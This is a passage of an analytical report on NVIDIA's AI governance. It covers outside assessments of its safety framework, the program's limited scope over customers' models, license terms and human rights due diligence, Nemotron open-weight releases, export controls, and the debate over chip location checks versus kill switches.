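Simkin and colleagues place little weight on exact scores. They designed the formula to help engineers compare different kinds of risk, such as threats to privacy and to safety, and decide which trade-offs to make. But a comparison that ignores the scale of harm can still rank risks in the wrong order.

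Engineers also choose their own safeguards. The framework describes requiring specific ones across so many models as impractical, and relies on closer oversight of riskier products instead. It links each level to a "maximum permissible harm", but gives no residual score above which NVIDIA would refuse to release a model.

### Outside assessments of the framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares NVIDIA's framework with those of eleven other companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, looked for nine common elements and found five in NVIDIA's framework:

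- protection of model weights, the learned values that make a model work, from theft
- safeguards for models in use
- conditions for halting development
- accountability
- a plan for updates

In NVIDIA's framework, METR did not find capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, a commitment to measure a model's full capabilities, or a schedule for evaluations. METR counted five elements in the framework, the same number as in Naver's, and only Cohere's had fewer.

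There are no stated conditions for halting deployment. Simkin and colleagues write that risk teams can intervene in decisions about product launches, but they do not specify what findings would require the teams to do so. There is a related gap in capability thresholds, although NVIDIA promised, as a signatory of the Seoul commitments, to define the level at which severe risks become intolerable.

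In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed assessment for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying, analyzing and reducing risks, and governing the process.

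Anthropic received the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. NVIDIA's score fell between them, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from any framework for each criterion would have scored 51%. The low scores therefore partly reflect a demanding standard, but companies could do much better by adopting one another's practices.

Every company in the study scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is consistent with the lack of a limit in NVIDIA's hazard scores. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues also criticized companies for leaving major decisions, such as whether to pause development, to their own discretion.

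Both assessments examined written policies, so they cannot establish what NVIDIA does in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. They also acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that scoring requires judgment. NVIDIA completed its FY26 report after both assessments came out. It linked to the framework in the report but did not discuss either assessment in its account of Trustworthy AI.

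NVIDIA has a reasonable defense against some of the criticism. Simkin and colleagues wrote that the company was not developing frontier models, which they define as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. They adapted a system for products ranging from shop cameras to robots, whereas most of the other companies wrote policies specifically about catastrophic risks. METR also noted NVIDIA's emphasis on risks in particular fields. Such a company has less need for detailed plans about dangers like a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But NVIDIA still needs to decide who can refuse a release and how much risk is too much, because those questions also arise with models for hospitals and cars.

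## What the program covers at a company that mainly sells chips

NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI review applies to the models NVIDIA makes but not to models other companies train on its chips. For those, NVIDIA relies mainly on contract terms, a human rights policy and checks on who may buy its hardware.

### The program's scope

NVIDIA stated the program's limits most clearly in its FY23 report, where it wrote that the initiative covered AI models, datasets, software development kits and frameworks "specifically authored by NVIDIA". The list left out chips and customers' models. The company referred readers to a separate section on human rights for its checks on how customers use its AI products.

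NVIDIA later dropped that sentence from its account of the program. Its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) described tools and processes that help customers, partners and "the ecosystem" build trustworthy AI. NVIDIA repeated this in FY26, changing "the ecosystem" to "the broader ecosystem".

Offering people tools is different from reviewing their work, so the program may be smaller than the new wording suggests. Suppose a bank trains a lending model on NVIDIA chips. It can scan the model with garak, copy the Model Card++ template and add NeMo Guardrails, or ignore all three. The annual reports describe no step at which the bank would register its model with NVIDIA, receive a risk level or answer to the AI Ethics Committee. The same applies to a leading AI laboratory that trains on NVIDIA hardware.

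### The supplier's argument

NVIDIA has not explained in one place why it should have less responsibility for customers' models than for its own. However, its human rights policy and annual reports contain most of an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. NVIDIA's chips are general-purpose.
2. Customers choose how to use them, and NVIDIA cannot foresee or monitor every use.
3. A company is responsible for what it controls.
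4. Therefore, NVIDIA is responsible for its own models, and customers are responsible for theirs.

The claims about general-purpose chips and customers' choices come from NVIDIA's *Human Rights Policy* (2022), which the company revised in FY26. In the 2022 text, NVIDIA noted that customers can reprogram a computer after buying it and wrote that it could not "monitor uses of NVIDIA GPUs in the field". NVIDIA did not state the premise about control, but the conclusion depends on it.

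NVIDIA's chips are largely general-purpose. The same GPU can render a game, simulate a storm or search for a face. That description is less accurate for products that NVIDIA adapts to one industry, such as its software for self-driving cars and hospitals, and a supplier can foresee the typical harms of a use it designs for. NVIDIA has also changed how it describes its products, from "programmable and general purpose in nature" in FY23 to "customizable and integrable across workflows and platforms" by FY25.

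Customers choose how to use NVIDIA's chips, but the company sometimes knows what they have chosen. In September 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation into American technology in Chinese state surveillance. According to the version in Fortune (2025), US companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance system. The Associated Press also reported that NVIDIA had written on the Chinese social network WeChat in 2022 that two surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips to train AI for patrol drones and for identifying people by their walk. Police in Beijing and Shanghai had been using Watrix's software since at least 2018. NVIDIA told the Associated Press that it no longer had relationships with the two firms.

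NVIDIA was publicizing these customers' work, so it did not need to monitor chips in the field to learn what the customers were doing. It is more plausible that NVIDIA would not know how a chip is used when the buyer resells it or rents it out by the hour. This case does not show that a particular chip led to a particular arrest.

The premise about control is the weakest, because NVIDIA's policy endorses the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set a broader standard. Under those principles, a company should try to prevent or reduce harms directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to them. How much it should do depends partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the other party does. NVIDIA has a lot of leverage because it is the main supplier of a product that AI developers badly need,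 and it can refuse a sale, attach conditions to it or stop supporting a customer.

NVIDIA could reply that its leverage over a sale does not qualify it to judge a customer's model. It would need access to confidential code and data to review the model, and would still know less about it than the developer. This is a good reason to keep customers' models out of the five-level risk system, but not to ignore who the customers are. In the 2022 policy, NVIDIA promised to check customers and to "restrict or cease business" with a partner if it learned of a concern that the partner was using its products in human rights abuses. The end of its relationships with Watrix and GEOAI is consistent with that promise, though export restrictions could also explain it.

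### What the license terms forbid

NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms of June 2024 cover customers' conduct. NVIDIA encourages customers to reduce bias and disclose limitations, and asks them to meet the legal and ethical requirements of their industry and reduce harm to vulnerable groups. It "expressly prohibits" only uses that violate the law, including harassment, illegal surveillance, and collecting biometric data without legally required consent.

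The prohibition therefore depends on local law. If a government legalizes police use of face recognition on protesters, that use is not illegal surveillance there. The terms also add little to a customer's existing duties, although they could give NVIDIA a contractual reason to act against a customer that breaks the law.

The terms apply to NVIDIA's "products or services" but do not list any. The phrase is broad enough to include chips. Like other contract terms, these bind only those who accept them, such as a developer who accepts a license that includes them. Someone who buys a used GPU, or rents one from a cloud company, may have no agreement with NVIDIA.

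The text contains no system for monitoring compliance, reporting violations or penalizing them. A month before the last revision, NVIDIA (2024) told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks companies' conduct, that it takes "appropriate action" if it discovers a customer violating its terms of use. It did not describe the action or give an example. Enforcement depends on NVIDIA discovering violations, and NVIDIA says in its own policy that it often cannot.

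### Due diligence on products and customers

NVIDIA's human rights work covers the question that its Trustworthy AI review leaves out, which is how other people use its products. In FY25 the company hired an independent firm to identify its most important human rights risks. The firm consulted people inside and outside NVIDIA and reviewed international standards, and groups within the company then validated the results. It identified five areas:

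- responsible minerals sourcing
- working conditions in the supply chain
- a clean, healthy and sustainable environment
- responsible product development
- responsible product use

NVIDIA lists product use as a separate risk from product development, which implies that its responsibility does not end with its own models. NVIDIA reported that the results guided the FY26 revision of its human rights policy. Its annual reports list the five areas but not the products, customers or countries that raised concerns about use.

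It is also unclear whether the firm spoke to people whom governments had surveilled using NVIDIA's technology. In August 2025, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found "no evidence" that NVIDIA engaged with affected people. The company's account could still be accurate, because the outsiders it consulted could have been investors or experts.

NVIDIA's description of its product checks became less specific. The FY23 and FY25 reports both describe an interdisciplinary team whose job included checking new products against the human rights policy and recommending ways to reduce any conflict. In the FY26 report, NVIDIA replaced that passage with a statement that it promotes responsible use through "responsible design" and tools that customers can use to make products safer.

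The FY25 text described a group with a task, so an outsider could have asked how many products the group had examined and what it had recommended. The FY26 text doesn't name anyone who could be asked. It also refers readers to the Trustworthy AI section for more on safe and ethical models, which is mostly about models NVIDIA makes.

A shareholder proposal asked NVIDIA's board to commission an independent report on how the company checks customers who might use its products for surveillance. The Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network supported by the UN, lists the proposal in *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION*. The proposal was withdrawn, which can happen because a company has made concessions or for other reasons.

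A separate proposal, in PRI's *Rationale for Engaging in Military Sales at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, challenges the supplier's argument on legal grounds. Its sponsors argued that companies and their executives can be liable under international humanitarian law for assisting those who commit abuses. If so, a supplier could be responsible for knowingly helping a customer even if it didn't control what the customer did. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder coalition, also lists a 2026 resolution on AI, conflict zones and military contracts as "Filed" (ICCR (2026)).

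### Nemotron and the definition of a frontier model

The program covers NVIDIA's own models, but many of them leave its control when people download them. The most prominent are the Nemotron language models, which the company releases as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. In the FY26 report, NVIDIA wrote that it had sped up releases of Nemotron and its Cosmos models "in support of market development". People who build on free models need chips to run them, so the releases also help the hardware business.

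Simkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, by which they meant models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which NVIDIA later signed, use a broader definition that includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

NVIDIA has released larger and more specialized Nemotron models since then. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists Nemotron 3 Ultra among the products in NVIDIA's June 2026 keynote in Taipei, and the company introduced Nemotron for Science on November 16. Open-weight models still trail the strongest closed ones, so these models almost certainly fall outside NVIDIA's definition, and probably outside the broader one too. The 2025 statement therefore credibly describes where NVIDIA's models rank.

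A model's capability ranking is a poor measure of its danger, however. Suppose a laboratory builds the first model that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but keeps it on its own servers and blocks dangerous requests. A year later, when more advanced models exist, NVIDIA releases an open-weight model as capable as the laboratory's. NVIDIA's model would not be a frontier model under either definition, but it could be more dangerous than the laboratory's because users could remove its safeguards.

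Nemotron is still reviewed under the narrow definition, and a model can be rated MR5, the highest risk level, even if better models exist. But Simkin and colleagues reserve some precautions for models with frontier capabilities, so a narrower definition means those precautions apply less often. Before deploying a model with those capabilities, NVIDIA would initially restrict access to its weights to essential staff and limit customers' ability to retrain it without safeguards.

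Duties also differ between a laboratory that runs its own model and a supplier whose model people download:

| Task | Laboratory that runs its own model | Supplier of a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Test the model with its safeguards | Also test it without safeguards, and after retraining |
| Controlling access | Verify users and limit their requests | Set license terms |
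| Detecting misuse | Monitor requests and block users | Rely mostly on reports from others |
| Fixing a dangerous flaw | Change or withdraw the model | Warn users and release a new version, while old copies remain in use |

NVIDIA lets developers try models on its own servers and also releases models for download. On its servers, according to Simkin and colleagues, it can record use, limit the rate of requests and restrict inputs and outputs. For downloaded models, it relies more on steps it takes before release, such as filtering harmful material out of the training data, scanning the model with garak and documenting its limits. The framework's last resort, removing a model from the market, would stop new downloads from NVIDIA but would not delete existing copies.

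Open release lets researchers study a model directly, and it lets a hospital run the model without sending patient records to another company. But NVIDIA cannot take the model back, so the decision to release it matters more than it would for a laboratory that can correct mistakes later.

### Who may buy the chips

A separate system, built around US export controls, determines who can have NVIDIA's chips. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. NVIDIA's 2022 policy described checking all customers against US government restrictions and hiring outside researchers when the company knew too little about a potential buyer.

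These checks did not keep restricted NVIDIA chips from reaching state-affiliated entities in China. C4ADS (2024), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, worked with The New York Times to identify 12 such entities that had bought the chips after the controls began. The finding does not establish that the buyers used the chips for surveillance, or that NVIDIA sold to them directly.

On November 17, 2026, NVIDIA announced a new board committee, the National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. It will meet at least quarterly and hire independent experts. NVIDIA's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee and to the chief executive. Colette Kress was interim chief executive at the time.

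NVIDIA expanded the compliance program on November 30, after Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive. It created the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to the chief executive and the board, and appointed a vice president to lead a new national security team. The company also said it would apply new US remote-access rules worldwide. Remote access matters because a customer can use a chip in another country over the internet without importing it.

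The board committee's announced duties are national security policy, export compliance and trade risk. The Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee oversees Trustworthy AI and human rights instead. Export compliance determines whether US law allows a buyer to have a chip, while human rights due diligence assesses whether the buyer is likely to abuse it. For example, a police force in a country friendly to the United States could easily pass the export check but still raise serious concerns about surveillance.

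### The dispute over controls built into chips

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before export. Some policy experts suggested that chips could also contain a kill switch to disable them remotely. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA that July over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market.

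David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, responded in August with a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He denied that NVIDIA's chips contained any of these. He argued against requiring them because hospitals, banks and power grids depend on the chips, and a built-in way for a government to shut them down would also be a target for hackers. Reber cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. He also warned that mandatory controls would damage trust in American technology. He did not object to software that finds a lost phone or monitors a computer, as long as the user chooses to install it.

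Supporters of location checks answer that these arguments apply mainly to kill switches. A location check does not have to be secret or able to turn anything off. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Frankfurt cannot be in China. Supporters argue that without such checks, export controls depend too heavily on paperwork and inspections, which smugglers can evade.

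Reber's case against kill switches is strong, because an attacker who gained control of one could disable essential services. The case against location checks is weaker, though the checks have limits. A reply may be slow only because the network is slow, a smuggler can disconnect a chip, and no one can tell from a chip's location what it is being used for.

NVIDIA has since moved toward the supporters' position on location. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. In the November 2026 announcement, NVIDIA said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) based outside the United States. The results can support audits by the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

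NVIDIA itself set this requirement for one group of customers, and it relies on a tool the customer runs rather than a control built permanently into every chip. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data center GPUs so far. According to NVIDIA's FY26 report, a single giant computer can contain several times that number.
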